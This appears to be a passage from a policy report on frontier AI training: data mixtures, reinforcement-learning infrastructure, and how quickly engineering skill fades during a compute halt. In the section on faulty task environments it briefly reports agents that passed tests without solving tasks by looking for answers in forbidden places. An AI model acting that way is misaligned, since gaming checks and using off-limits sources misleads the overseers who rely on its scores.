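Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in *Repetition Mismatch*. They mixed web text with WikiText, a collection of good Wikipedia articles with 117 million tokens, and looked for the WikiText share that gave the lowest loss on other WikiText articles. For a model with 1.17 billion parameters and 3.74 billion training tokens, the best share was 15%. The estimate from a run one-sixteenth as long, with the full WikiText, was 100%, because even that share meant only two passes over WikiText. When the researchers also shrank the sources to one-sixteenth of their size, the estimate was 5%.

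An error of 10 percentage points is much better than one of 85, but 5% is still only a third of the best amount. The researchers repeated the test with five model sizes and with a second source, a collection of medical abstracts. In all ten cases, the shortest run with shrunken sources underestimated the best share for the scarce one. A likely reason is that the shrunken source has too little distinct text to justify a larger share.

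Shrinking the sources also saves less than it first appears to. Each trial with the shrunken sources used about 6% of the tokens of the full run. Testing two lengths with the full WikiText and extrapolating linearly used 19% and came within 9 percentage points. With three or four lengths, extrapolation was more accurate than shrinking for the largest model, but it used 44% and 94% of the tokens, respectively. A single shrunken run was not enough with three sources, and frontier runs have many more.

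A more serious difficulty is that proxy runs normally use smaller models too. Zhou and colleagues kept the model the same in each comparison, but their results for different models, all trained on 3.74 billion tokens, show how much size matters:

| Parameters | Best share of WikiText | Passes |
|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 75% | 24 |
| 124 million | 35% | 11 |
| 345 million | 20% | 6 |
| 757 million | 15% | 5 |
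| 1.17 billion | 15% | 5 |

An engineer who matched the number of passes exactly but tested a 30-million-parameter model would recommend five times too much WikiText for the largest model. The best share of WikiText stopped falling between the two largest models, which is encouraging, but those models are close in size.

*Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) gives more support to shrinking. It found that the best number of passes depended only mildly on model size and hardly at all on how much distinct text the source had. The predictability of the text mattered most, with more predictable sources tolerating more passes. If that holds for much larger models, engineers could measure each source's limit on a small proxy model and use it for the full run. The disagreement about model size matters because a frontier model may have a thousand times as many parameters as its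 proxy.

### Changing the mixture during the run

Engineers don't have to keep one mixture throughout, and mid-training is a planned change to it. StepFun divided the training of its 196-billion-parameter model into four stages:

| Stage | Tokens | Emphasis |
|---|---|---|
| First part of pretraining | 14.6 trillion | Broad range of text |
| Second part of pretraining | 3 trillion | More code, records of software projects and high-quality knowledge |
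| First part of mid-training | 386 billion | Software engineering and tool use |
| Second part of mid-training | 364 billion | Long documents and long reasoning tasks |

In the first part of mid-training, 21% of the tokens came from the earlier pretraining data, to keep the sudden change in data from disrupting the model. In the second part, the share was 3%.

Saving scarce text for the end of training also reduces repetition. The 100-billion-token source in the example could make up 20% of a 750-billion-token mid-training phase with only 1.5 passes.

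Late changes are easier to test than the original mixture, because engineers can copy a checkpoint of the real model, train it briefly on each candidate and compare the results. The Allen Institute for AI used such trials to choose the mid-training data for OLMo 3, an open model it released in 2025. On the hypothetical trillion-parameter model, a trial with 10 billion tokens would cost about $83,000, or 0.03% of the run. It would show how the full-sized model responds to new data, but not how the model would have turned out with a different mixture from the start.

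Not every change during a run is a response to what the model has learned. The K2-Horizon team changed the mixture of its largest model after 7 trillion of 15 trillion tokens because its data had not been ready when training began. It chose the second mixture so that the two phases together would match the mixture of its other models. If the first phase has T₁ tokens and a share p₁ of some source, and the whole run should have a share p, then the share in the second phase must be

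p₂ = (pT − p₁T₁) / (T − T₁)

For example, if web text made up 28% of the first phase and the target was 33%, it would have to make up 37% of the second. Mid-training exists because the order of the data matters, but the formula assumes that it doesn't.

After a change in the data mixture, the training loss is a poor guide. In K2-Horizon's largest model, the loss was still higher at the end of pretraining than before the switch. The new text may be harder to predict, so a higher loss doesn't mean the change failed. Engineers have to rely on benchmarks, which can also mislead. During mid-training of the family's 3.7-billion-parameter model, scores fell by about 28 percentage points on a test of general knowledge and reasoning and by 15 on a mathematics test, with no spike in the loss. Both scores had recovered by the next checkpoint the team tested, so a team that reacted immediately might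 have abandoned a good mixture.

### What is written down and what rests on experience

Much of this work is now written down as formulas and code. The 2026 survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* cites further methods based on convex minimisation, Bayesian optimisation and reinforcement learning. The K2-Horizon team released much of its training data and the code that processed it. A new team could use all of this without having trained a large model.

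Engineers using the formulas still have to propose the candidate mixtures, choose which benchmarks count, and decide how far to trust a curve beyond the data. The K2-Horizon team chose an extrapolation over its best measurements, and the extrapolation matched the team's prior belief that web text would benefit larger models. Engineers who have seen such predictions succeed or fail in earlier large runs are better placed to make that decision.

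It is unclear how much those engineers have learned. They see how the chosen mixture turned out but never how the rejected ones would have done, and a new model usually differs from the last in its design and size as well as its data. A lab that completes two frontier runs a year gets only two results, both difficult to interpret. Someone who has debugged hundreds of hardware failures has had much better feedback.

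There is too little public evidence on frontier mixtures to settle the question. *DeepSeek-V4* describes the data for a 33-trillion-token run in two paragraphs, naming categories such as mathematics, code, web pages and long documents but giving no shares. Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3 gave rough shares of 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% other languages. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have published no comparable breakdown for their latest models. Wang and colleagues write that data teams at frontier companies routinely use small models to choose data mixtures, but no company has published how often those choices turn out to be right.

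A compute cap would leave most of the practice intact. All the small experiments described here fit easily under the earlier example of a cap of 10²⁴ operations per run, and a limit of 10,000 chips per organisation would hardly affect them. Under the 10²⁴ cap, a model with 5 billion parameters could train on 33 trillion tokens, so engineers could see the effect of 66 passes directly, though only in a small model. But they could no longer check their predictions against new trillion-parameter models, and each year they would have to extrapolate from older large runs to newer kinds of data.

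## Running reinforcement learning at the largest scale

Reinforcement learning used to be a minor part of training. Until about September 2024, most language models used roughly 100 times as much computation for pretraining as for all later training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Labs then found that models learned to reason better with much more reinforcement learning. OpenAI's o3 used over ten times as much as its predecessor o1 (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, 2025). By 2026 reinforcement learning runs were so large that the main run OpenAI held back after the July attack was one of them.

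### How a step works

Many systems divide the chips into two groups that run different software. Generators use the model to produce attempts at tasks, and trainers compute gradients and update the weights. Before the attempts reach the trainers, ordinary processors score them by checking an answer or running a program's tests, though some tasks need a model as the judge. The trainers then send the new weights back to the generators. Khatri and colleagues used 64 GPUs as generators and 16 as trainers in their 80-GPU runs.

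Most of those runs used 48 problems per step, with 16 attempts at each. An attempt's advantage is its score minus the average score for the same problem. Suppose a correct attempt scores 1, a wrong one scores −1, and 4 of the 16 are correct. The average is −0.5, so correct attempts have an advantage of 1.5 and wrong ones −0.5. The advantage sets how strongly the update raises or lowers the probability of an attempt's tokens. If all 16 attempts get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

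In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training data during the run, whereas pretraining text exists beforehand. A fault that changes the model therefore also changes the data it trains on next. A step can take minutes or hours instead of seconds, so engineers have far fewer measurements to judge a run by.

### Waiting for the longest attempts

*Heddle* (2026) timed agents that use software tools and found that the slowest attempt took over four times as long as the median. Adding chips barely speeds up a slow attempt, because the model has to write each token before it can start the next. *DORA* (2026) notes that memory speed limits this work more than computing power does.

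Waiting for the longest attempts slows training even on a small cluster. In *BatchGen* (2026), 16 GPUs generated 256 attempts per step, and the last few attempts took up 30% to 80% of the generation time. *TIDE* (2026) reports that idle and underused GPUs waste a total of 17% to 40% of the GPU-hours in each step. Larger batches are more likely to include a very long attempt. If one attempt in 1,000 takes more than an hour, a batch of 768 has a 54% chance of including one, and a batch of 10,000 almost certainly will.

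Engineers can't simply discard the long attempts, because the model learns a lot from them. Cutting them short can also destabilize training. In runs by Khatri and colleagues, training typically became unstable when 10% to 15% of attempts hit the length limit, and it did not recover without intervention. Their original method broke down this way after about 3,500 GPU-hours, so a shorter trial would have missed the problem.

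### Learning from out-of-date weights

Asynchronous training avoids most of the waiting. The trainers update the model as soon as enough attempts are ready, while the generators keep working on the rest. A long attempt may then come from weights that are several updates old. In the method Khatri and colleagues chose, the generators switch to new weights mid-attempt, and the trainers pause if they get eight updates ahead. This method needed less computation than alternating between generation and training. *Seer* (2025) reports that many engineers still prefer to wait for every attempt because they expect more stable learning.

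To correct for old weights, the update multiplies each token's contribution by the importance ratio:

ρ = π_train(token; new weights) / π_gen(token; old weights)

Here π_gen is the probability the generating software assigned to the token when sampling it, and π_train is the probability the training software assigns to it now. If the updated model is twice as likely to choose a token as the old one was, the token counts double.

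### When the two programs disagree

The ratio can differ from 1 even if the weights are the same, because the two programs add numbers in different orders and round differently. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, split it into two factors:

ρ = [π_train(new) / π_train(old)] × [π_train(old) / π_gen(old)]

The first factor reflects what the model has learned since the attempt. The second, the mismatch ratio k, would be 1 if the programs agreed.

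Suppose the generating software gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the training software gives it 0.4. In 1,000 samples, the token appears about 500 times, when the training software's probability would produce about 400. The update therefore gives the token 25% too much weight, which multiplying by k = 0.8 corrects. Many methods also ignore some tokens whose ratio is far from 1, to keep the model from changing too much at once. A mismatch between the two programs can trigger that limit before the model has changed at all.

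Large disagreements are rare but do occur in small models. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) found tokens for which the two probabilities differed by as much as 1.0, meaning that one program gave the token a probability near 1 and the other gave it a probability near 0. If the generator gives a token a probability of 0.001 and the trainer gives it 0.5, the exact correction gives that token 500 times the weight. In a mixture-of-experts model that Yu and colleagues measured, their upper bound on the gradient's error was more than 20 times as high with exact correction as without correction.

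Engineers therefore cap the ratio and accept some bias. A fixed cap mostly affects tokens the model was unsure of, as this identity shows:

k = p + (1 − p)e^ε

Here p is the trainer's probability for the token, and ε measures the disagreement in log-odds, where its typical size hardly depends on p. If e^ε is 3, k is 2.8 for a token with p = 0.1 but only 1.02 for one with p = 0.99. Yu and colleagues instead use the cap 1 + λ(1 − p), which is tighter for confident tokens. It gave the best average score on all three of their models. But when the cap became finer than the rounding of the stored probabilities, average accuracy fell from 34.8% to 29.0%, until they set a minimum width.

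The mismatch is worse in mixture-of-experts models because their routers are sensitive to rounding. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, ran about 20 million tokens through the training and inference programs with a 30-billion-parameter model. About 10% of routing decisions differed, and 94% of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer. Tokens whose probabilities differed by more than a factor of two between the two programs were about ten times as common as in a dense model, which has no experts.

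Their remedy, routing replay, records the generator's choice of experts and makes the trainer use the same ones. This halved the overall mismatch, bringing it close to the dense model's, but slowed training by 3.45%. *Relax* (2026) measured a smaller reduction, about 38%, on two other training systems. In the *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026), replay made previously unstable high learning rates usable. The report also warns that a mismatch often shows up only as slow learning or a plateau, which an engineer could easily blame on the data or the learning rate.

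Higher precision also helps. When Khatri and colleagues computed the model's last layer in 32 bits during both training and generation, the estimated ceiling on its score rose from 0.52 to 0.61. The change made little difference to that model once they had improved the rest of the method, but it still helped a larger mixture-of-experts model. DeepSeek wrote its calculation software to give bit-for-bit identical results in training and generation.

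Agents add another mismatch, because the model may train on tokens it never generated. This happens when the software stores an agent's output as text and later splits it into tokens again, but differently. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) reports this in about 40% of attempts with around 200 turns.

### Faulty task environments

For each attempt, an agent learning to program needs a sandbox, an isolated environment with the right files and software. Sandboxes can be slow to start. In *RollArt* (2025), a step took 366 seconds on average when the environments worked and 513 seconds when some timed out.

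Wrong sandbox results are more harmful than slow ones. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* describes frequent training crashes with an earlier model. The team blamed the learning algorithm and spent considerable effort adjusting it, but an audit then found that the sandbox had failed in about 16% of attempts. Nearly full disks made some sandboxes so slow that they timed out, and wrong system settings reversed the verdict on 6% to 7% of samples. Fixing these faults brought the error rate below 2% and made training collapses about a tenth as frequent.

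In *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026), silent faults in the environment held runs at a score of about 47, while similar runs reached 73 to 74 after the team fixed the faults. A server crash has the same effect on the training update as a wrong answer, so the team excluded attempts that ended in one. It still counted crashes caused by the agent, such as those from an infinite loop, but could not always tell the two kinds of crash apart.

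Agents can also pass a test without solving the task, so engineers have to investigate high scores as well as low ones. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) report in *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* that some agents looked for answers in places they were not supposed to use, and that others crashed the machine with ordinary commands.

### Recovering each role separately

An idle chip is a warning sign in pretraining, but in reinforcement learning a generator may be idle because it is waiting for a test to finish. *Role-Based Fault Tolerance System for LLM RL Post-Training* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) describes RobustRL, which therefore uses different rules for trainers and generators. It treats a trainer as faulty if its GPU does no matrix arithmetic for five minutes during the training phase. If a generator produces nothing for 60 seconds, RobustRL checks whether the machine still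 responds before replacing it.

When a generator fails, the others take over its attempts. When a trainer fails, all the trainers restart from the last step, but separate generators keep working, and one of their machines can replace the broken one. The system can save a checkpoint after every step because each save pauses training for only about three seconds.

The team tested RobustRL on 128 GPUs by killing the trainers once every 10 steps. On a mathematics task with an 8-billion-parameter model, effective training time was over 80%, compared with about 60% for ByteDance's method of restarting the whole job. Across the tests, training finished 8.4% to 17.4% sooner. The difference in effective time may understate the benefit, because the measure counts repeated attempts as useful work. However, Chen and colleagues at Zhejiang University acknowledge that existing diagnostic tools struggle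 to find the cause when one role's fault shows up in another.

DeepSeek's cluster also interrupts jobs deliberately when more urgent work needs the chips. *DeepSeek-V4* explains that restarting unfinished attempts from scratch would bias the model towards short answers. Suppose half of all attempts take 1 minute and half take 30, and interruptions come at random every 30 minutes on average. A short attempt has a 97% chance of finishing without an interruption, compared with 37% for a long one. If the system replaced every interrupted attempt with a new one, only 28% of the finished attempts would be long.

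DeepSeek avoids this by logging every token as the model writes it and, after an interruption, continuing from the last one. The sandbox has to continue from the same point, so it logs commands and their results, which prevents the system from running a command twice. Starting with DeepSeek-V4.1, the program that manages each attempt runs outside the GPU job, so it survives an interruption.

DeepSeek also reduced the need for one enormous run. It used reinforcement learning to train separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics and coding, then trained a single model to imitate more than ten of them. This replaced the stage that trained earlier models on all subjects together.

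### How well early results predicted later ones

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours studying how scores rise with computation. They fitted a curve that levels off:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R is the share of held-out problems the model solves after C GPU-hours, R₀ is its starting score, and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the number of GPU-hours at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. For an 8-billion-parameter model, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run predicted the score at 100,000. For a larger mixture of experts, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours predicted the score at 45,000.

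These predictions were easier than they may seem. Based on the fitted values (C_mid = 10,909 and B = 1.70), the smaller model had made 93% of its possible gain by 50,000 GPU-hours and 98% by 100,000. Both predictions also extended a run that was already under way, whereas proxy runs are used to predict how a different, larger model will behave. A 100,000-chip cluster also uses 100,000 GPU-hours in only one hour.

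The curves are more useful for showing how a short trial can mislead. In one comparison, longer attempts raised the ceiling from 0.610 to 0.645 but slowed early progress. According to the fitted curves, the run with shorter attempts had made 70% of its possible gain by 4,000 GPU-hours, while the run with longer attempts had made only 12%. A team that stopped there would have chosen the method with the lower ceiling. Larger batches also looked worse early on and did better later. Fitting a curve can reveal this, but only if the method stays stable. Ceilings also varied by up to 0.015 between repeated runs of the same method.

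Research in 2026 has not settled how far such curves can be trusted. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fitted curves to the first 200 steps of its runs and extended them to step 350. A curve with a ceiling and one that rises forever both fitted well, so the data could not show where improvement would stop. For one coding benchmark, the fitted curve had a perfect score as its ceiling and reached half the gain only after more than a million GPU-hours. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) found that the best number of attempts per problem rises with computation and then levels off at a point that depends on the model and the problems. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026), which covers reinforcement learning more generally, argues that no scaling law holds for arbitrary environments.

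### Which problems appear in modest runs

Engineers can practise on most of these problems without a frontier run. They can measure the mismatch without training anything, by running the same text through both programs. Long attempts cause delays even on 16 GPUs.

Environments also fail in modest runs. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes 122 runs at Amazon, most on 16 GPUs, that used an average of 26,000 sandboxes each. In a stress test, cancelled requests left at least 4,181 more sandboxes running than there were places for agents. Of 500 reference solutions, 15 passed or failed depending on test conditions, such as whether the sandbox had network access.

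Larger runs put much more strain on shared services. Amazon's peak was 132 requests for new sandboxes in one second, while DeepSeek's platform can create more than 5,000 a second. A single DeepSeek job may request 32,000 sandboxes, and Huang and colleagues at DeepSeek report about 380,000 running at once. Engineers could rehearse such a burst by replaying recorded commands without a model, since this mainly needs ordinary processors.

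Practice with very large models is harder to replace. These models take more time and computation to run through the environments, which slows every experiment. Epoch AI believes this was one reason OpenAI concentrated its reinforcement learning for GPT-5 on a smaller model than GPT-4.5. During a halt, companies would presumably still serve finished models to customers and run agents in sandboxes, so they would keep practicing much of the work of generating outputs. But they would get no practice at updating a trillion-parameter model while it works on thousands of long tasks.

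The cap of 10²⁴ operations in the earlier example would permit a run like the largest one by Khatri and colleagues, whose 100,000 GPU-hours come to about 1.4 × 10²³ operations at the speed of the hypothetical chips. The rules would also have to specify whether generation counts. With 64 of every 80 GPUs generating, a cap that counted only the work of the 16 that train would allow a run five times as large.

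## How fast unused skills fade and how fast they are relearned

No study has measured how quickly engineers lose the ability to run a large training job. The halts of 2026 were too short to show any loss, and AI companies publish nothing that would let an outsider estimate it. The closest evidence comes from psychologists, who have retested people after months without practice, and from economists, who have estimated how much experience shipyards and aircraft factories lose when production slows. Their estimates of how much remains after a year range from almost nothing to nearly all of it.

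### What individuals lose

Psychologists usually measure skill loss in standard deviations, dividing the drop in average performance by the spread between people. In the best-known meta-analysis, published in 1998, Winfred Arthur and colleagues found a loss of about 0.1 standard deviations within a day of training and 1.4 after more than a year without practice. After a loss of 1.4, an average performer would do worse than 92% of the group did before the break. People lost more skill on cognitive tasks than on physical ones, and their accuracy declined more than their speed.

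Tatel (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, points out that earlier reviews relied mainly on gaps of days or weeks. A newer meta-analysis, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), combines 1,344 results from 457 reports. People who stopped using a skill lost half of their gains from training after about 6.5 months on accuracy tests, 13 months on speed tests and 11 months on tests that mixed the two. Accuracy fell by 0.08 standard deviations a month, or about 1 standard deviation a year, which is slower than the 1998 figure suggests.

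All the skills in the newer analysis are physical, such as inserting a breathing tube, so they are an imperfect stand-in for reading a loss curve. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training* covers skills closer to office work. It found a loss of 0.08 standard deviations within a day and between 0.24 and 0.84 after longer gaps, but no clear linear relationship between the loss and the length of the gap, which is a reason to be careful about applying any monthly rate to a particular job.

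How fast a skill fades also depends on the kind of task. *Forgetting and the Learning Curve* distinguishes continuous control, such as riding a bicycle, where forgetting may be negligible, from procedures, such as operating a computer, where it may be considerable. *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting* (David and Brachet, 2011) cites evidence that people lose fixed sequences of steps fastest. It also cites evidence that speed fades faster than accuracy, but both meta-analyses found the reverse, so it is unsettled which fades faster.

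Restarting a 100,000-chip job follows a fixed sequence of steps, but engineers have automated most of them, so nobody has to remember those. None of these studies tested a skill like deciding whether an alarming measurement is harmless, which follows no fixed sequence.

Most experiments also test beginners. The subjects in *Forgetting and the Learning Curve* practised for four to eight hours and came back up to 114 days later, whereas an engineer on a frontier run may have years of experience. According to David and Brachet, forgetting depends mainly on how much a person has learned and how much time has passed.

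Medicine is a closer parallel, because doctors often stay in the profession after they stop doing its hardest procedures. Tatel cites surgical trainees who returned from research posts. The trainees and their supervisors felt that the trainees had become worse at complex techniques, though this was an impression and not a test result. Engineers would be in a similar position if they continued to train smaller models during a halt.

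### Experience as a stock that shrinks

An organisation can lose a skill even if none of its members forgets anything, because people leave. Economists therefore estimate the loss for the organisation as a whole. If E_t is its stock of experience in month t, q_t is its output in that month, and δ is the fraction of experience it keeps from one month to the next, then

E_t = δE_(t−1) + q_(t−1)

With δ equal to 1, experience is simply everything the organisation has ever produced. With a lower δ, recent output counts for more than old output. If production stops, a fraction δⁿ of the stock is left after n months:

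| Kept each month | Half gone after | Left after one year | Left after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 17 months | 61% | 38% |
| 75% | 2.4 months | 3% | 0.1% |

To convert experience into performance, economists use a learning curve:

L = A × E^β

L is the labour needed for one unit of output, A is a constant and β is a negative number. Benkard estimated a β of about −0.63 for an airliner in *Learning and Forgetting*, which means that doubling the stock of experience cuts the labour per plane by about 35%. On that curve, a factory that kept 96% of its experience each month would need 36% more labour per plane after a year without production and 85% more after two years. If it kept only 75% each month, it would need almost nine times as much labour per plane after one year.

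### Why the estimates differ so much

Some of the fastest published rates come from the American yards that mass-produced Liberty cargo ships during the Second World War. Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple concluded in 1990 that the yards lost 15% to 25% of their experience every month, according to a summary by César Hidalgo that *The Organisational Forgetting Curve* quotes. At those rates, 3% to 14% would be left after a year.

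Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, rebuilt the data from records in the US National Archives, which let him account for changes in what the yards were building. Such changes can raise costs even if nobody forgets anything. His estimates of forgetting were much smaller and "may well be zero". Hidalgo's summary gives Thompson's rate as 3% to 6% a month, which would leave between 48% and 69% after a year, though Thompson's own conclusion allows for no forgetting.

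Benkard studied the L-1011, an airliner of which Lockheed built 250 between 1970 and 1984. By the 112th plane, the labour per plane had fallen to about a sixth of what the first one took. It then rose again even though total output was still growing, which an ordinary learning curve cannot explain. Allowing experience to fade accounted for about three quarters of the variation that the ordinary curve left unexplained. Different versions of the calculation put δ, the share of experience kept each month, between 0.946 and 0.960, which would leave 51% to 61% after a year.

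Part of Lockheed's setback came from a new version of the plane with a shorter fuselage, which the company began building in 1978. Benkard estimates that only about 70% of Lockheed's experience carried over between the two versions, so the first of the new planes took about 25% more labour than an old one would have. When he left this effect out, δ fell from 0.960 to 0.952, because the calculation then attributed the extra labour for the new version to forgetting.

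Other omitted causes could have the same effect. *Is forgetting a problem?* (Clement, 2011) describes a challenge to the Lockheed result by Morris Kleiner, Jerry Nickelsburg and Adam Pilarski. Nickelsburg and Pilarski had been economists at the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas and knew what happened on its assembly line when production slowed. They could explain a rise in the cost of the company's MD-80 by parts shortages, strikes and the grounding of planes already in service, which led airlines to demand parts from unfinished planes. When they applied the same method to Lockheed's L-1011, they found a much smaller role for forgetting.

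That challenge is also weakened by a lack of Lockheed data on parts shortages, which forced the three economists to use a substitute measure. Benkard had considered and rejected supply disruptions, but he tested the effects of a strike and of input prices, not of missing parts. The Lockheed figure is best read as an upper limit on how fast skills faded at that factory, and the early Liberty ship figures are probably too high.

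Estimating δ for an AI company would be even harder. When production is steady, the same data can fit either slow learning with no forgetting or faster learning with some forgetting. Benkard could tell these apart only because Lockheed's output varied between 4 and 42 planes a year and he had figures for 238 planes. Two frontier runs a year would provide far too few data points.

### How staff turnover enters

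Turnover may explain much of what economists call forgetting at Lockheed. When orders fell, the company laid off workers, and when orders returned, it often had to train new ones. Its union contract made this worse by letting senior workers take over junior workers' jobs. One opening could move as many as ten people into work they had to learn. Benkard suggests that a company could slow the loss of skills by avoiding layoffs even when it has too little work.

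David and Brachet separated the two effects using records of ambulance calls to injured people in Mississippi. They measured performance by the time from the alert to the patient's arrival at hospital, and could follow each paramedic's work history. An ambulance company kept about 70% of its experience from one quarter to the next, which leaves about 25% after a year.

To find the causes, they estimated separate rates for paramedics who stayed and for those who left. In the version with the most controls, a company kept a fraction λ = 0.77 of the stayers' experience each quarter and γ = 0.37 of the leavers'. If new employees' calls add as much to the company's experience as those of veterans, turnover accounts for this share of the loss of an average leaver's experience:

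(λ − γ) / (1 − γ) = 64%

Individual skill decay accounts for the other 36%. David and Brachet conclude that turnover did about twice as much damage.

At these rates, a team whose members all stayed would retain 35% of its experience after a year. If 30% of an equally experienced team left at the start, 25% of its experience would remain. These numbers illustrate the calculation and are not a forecast for engineers. The paramedics were still working, so their λ mostly measures how much less an old call counts than a recent one.

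When an engineer moves from one AI company to another, the first company loses the engineer's skill but the field keeps it. Under a worldwide halt, what matters is the field's smaller loss, from people who retire, change profession or get out of practice. An international agreement that relied on a single company's rate of skill loss would therefore overstate how much skill the whole field had lost.

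### What the formula implies for a halt

Take a lab that has completed a frontier run every six months for years, and count each run as one unit of experience. The formula gives its stock just after the latest run:

| | δ = 0.96 | δ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Just after a run | 4.6 runs | 1.2 runs |
| Six months later, when the next run is due | 3.6 runs | 0.2 runs |
| After a halt of one year | 2.8 runs | 0.04 runs |
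| After a halt of two years | 1.7 runs | 0.001 runs |

The lower δ is hard to believe for this kind of work because it implies that the lab loses more than 80% of its experience in the normal interval between runs. With the higher δ, a lab that halts for a year loses less than one run's worth of experience beyond what it would lose in an ordinary six-month interval.

Both columns assume that the lab does nothing useful in the meantime. If it continued with smaller permitted runs at the same pace, and learned a fraction θ as much from each as from a frontier run, its experience would never fall below a fraction θ of the old level. If θ were 70%, as at Lockheed, the lab would need at most 25% more labour than before, however long the halt lasted. Benkard regards 70% as an upper limit for two entirely different aircraft. Nobody has estimated θ for training runs, and it surely differs between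 skills. The strictness of the limit on run size determines θ, so it could matter more than how long the limit lasts.

### How fast practice restores a skill

The same formula also predicts relearning. If output returns to its old rate, the gap between the current stock of experience and its old level is multiplied by δ every month. An organisation with δ = 0.96 would have 61% of its experience after a one-year halt and only 76% after another year of normal work. With δ = 0.75, it would lose 97% in the first year and recover nearly all of it in the second. An organisation that forgets quickly can also rebuild quickly because most of its experience came from recent work.

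Real organisations may recover faster than this. Clement reports that costs at both Lockheed and McDonnell Douglas rose only slightly around strikes and soon returned to normal. Lockheed's 1977 strike lasted three months, and at δ = 0.96 a stop of that length would raise the labour per plane by about 8%, so the small rise fits the formula. But under the formula, closing half the gap would take 17 months, which is much slower than the recovery Clement describes. However, supervisors kept working on the line during the strikes, and the ordinary workers presumably came back to the same jobs, which may not be true after a long halt in AI training.

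The evidence on individuals is mixed. In a study that Tatel cites, brief refresher exercises often failed to restore soldiers' knowledge of how to operate a tank's weapons. *Procedural skill retention and decay* also warns that many experiments fail to separate retention from relearning. If a test consists of several attempts, people improve as they take it, so the average score understates how much they had lost. This matters for a frontier run because the early attempts are the expensive ones.

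### Retraining GPT-4 with a small team

OpenAI's engineers were much more optimistic in their April 2025 discussion of GPT-4.5. They estimated that five to ten people could by then retrain GPT-4, a 2023 model whose credits list hundreds of contributors. GPT-4.5 had taken hundreds of people and almost all of the company's effort, according to a remark that Deciphr AI quotes.

The estimate depends on conditions that a long halt would remove. The small team would use the software that OpenAI had just improved for GPT-4.5, would come straight from a larger and harder run, and would need a cluster that already worked well. In the same discussion, the engineers said that failures are much more frequent early in a new hardware generation and drop as people come to understand it. A team that returned after two years might have to start on chips that nobody had yet used at full scale.

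Repeating GPT-4 is also easier than training a new model, because the team would know from the start that the design could be trained and roughly how the loss should behave. Preparations for GPT-4.5 began about a year before training, and the engineers designed the model and the computing system together for the last six to nine months. They still started training with unsolved problems, including the summation bug.

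The estimate is therefore good evidence that a lab can turn hard-won experience into software and written methods that a few people can use. We can infer little from it about how well those people would do after years without a large run, and OpenAI has not described a test of this. If the software and hardware remained usable, repeating the last run before a halt might be fairly easy, but a run ten times as large would be harder.

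### How quickly newcomers have reached large runs

New companies also indicate how long the skill takes to acquire. xAI launched in July 2023 with about a dozen founders, most of them from OpenAI, Google, DeepMind or Microsoft. A year later it began training on a new cluster in Memphis, which it expanded to 100,000 GPUs. It released Grok 3, trained on that cluster, in February 2025, 19 months after launching. Before that, it had trained two generations of Grok on smaller clusters.

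DeepSeek began in 2023 as an offshoot of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund. In December 2024 it released DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter model that it had trained on 2,048 GPUs in less than two months without any rollbacks. Many of DeepSeek's researchers were recent graduates, but the group already had experience with large clusters because High-Flyer had been running one of about 10,000 GPUs since 2021.

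Arcee AI, an American start-up with about 30 employees, had mostly adapted other companies' models until 2025. In January 2026 it released Trinity Large, a 400-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. It pretrained the model on 17 trillion tokens in 33 days on 2,048 GPUs, with help from a more experienced infrastructure company.

By the 6ND rule, training DeepSeek-V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations and training Trinity Large took about 1.3 × 10²⁴. The hypothetical frontier run described earlier would need about 55 times as much computation as DeepSeek-V3 and 140 times as much as Trinity Large. Neither company had to keep 100,000 chips working together, so only xAI's case provides direct evidence about the problems of very large clusters.

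These cases suggest that a capable team can reach a large run within one or two years, but the newcomers relied heavily on other organizations' experience. xAI hired people who had worked at leading labs, and all three companies could read recent papers and use software that others were testing on large clusters at the time. After a long worldwide halt, a newcomer could not hire anyone who had just finished a frontier run. The cases are also a biased sample, because companies that tried and failed rarely publish what went wrong.

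### Whether a lab would catch up after a pause

People who expect unused skill to matter little often argue that a pause would only delay progress, which would then catch up all at once. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* compares two possibilities. After a two-year pause, a lab might resume at its old pace and stay two years behind for good, or it might jump to where it would have been without the pause.

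Suppose the biggest runs grow fourfold a year and a lab stops for two years. One year after it resumes, its largest run would be 4 times the size of its last one before the pause if it continued at the old pace, 16 times if it made up half the lost time, and 64 times if it caught up completely.

The case for catching up after a cap on training runs is that other progress can continue during the cap. Chip makers can keep building better and cheaper chips, and researchers can keep improving methods on small models. When the cap ended, a lab with enough money could buy far more computing power than before. If the size of a training run depends mainly on money and chips, little would prevent the lab from using all of that computing power at once.

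Against this, AI Impacts argues that labs learn by doing progressively larger runs. A run of 10²⁸ operations would go better if the lab had completed one of 10²⁷ a year earlier, though nobody knows how much better. Better models also bring in revenue and investment, help with research and make it easier to keep good staff, so a lab that stops would lose some of what it needs to catch up. AI Impacts puts the answer "somewhere in the middle" and doubts that history offers a close enough parallel to settle the matter.

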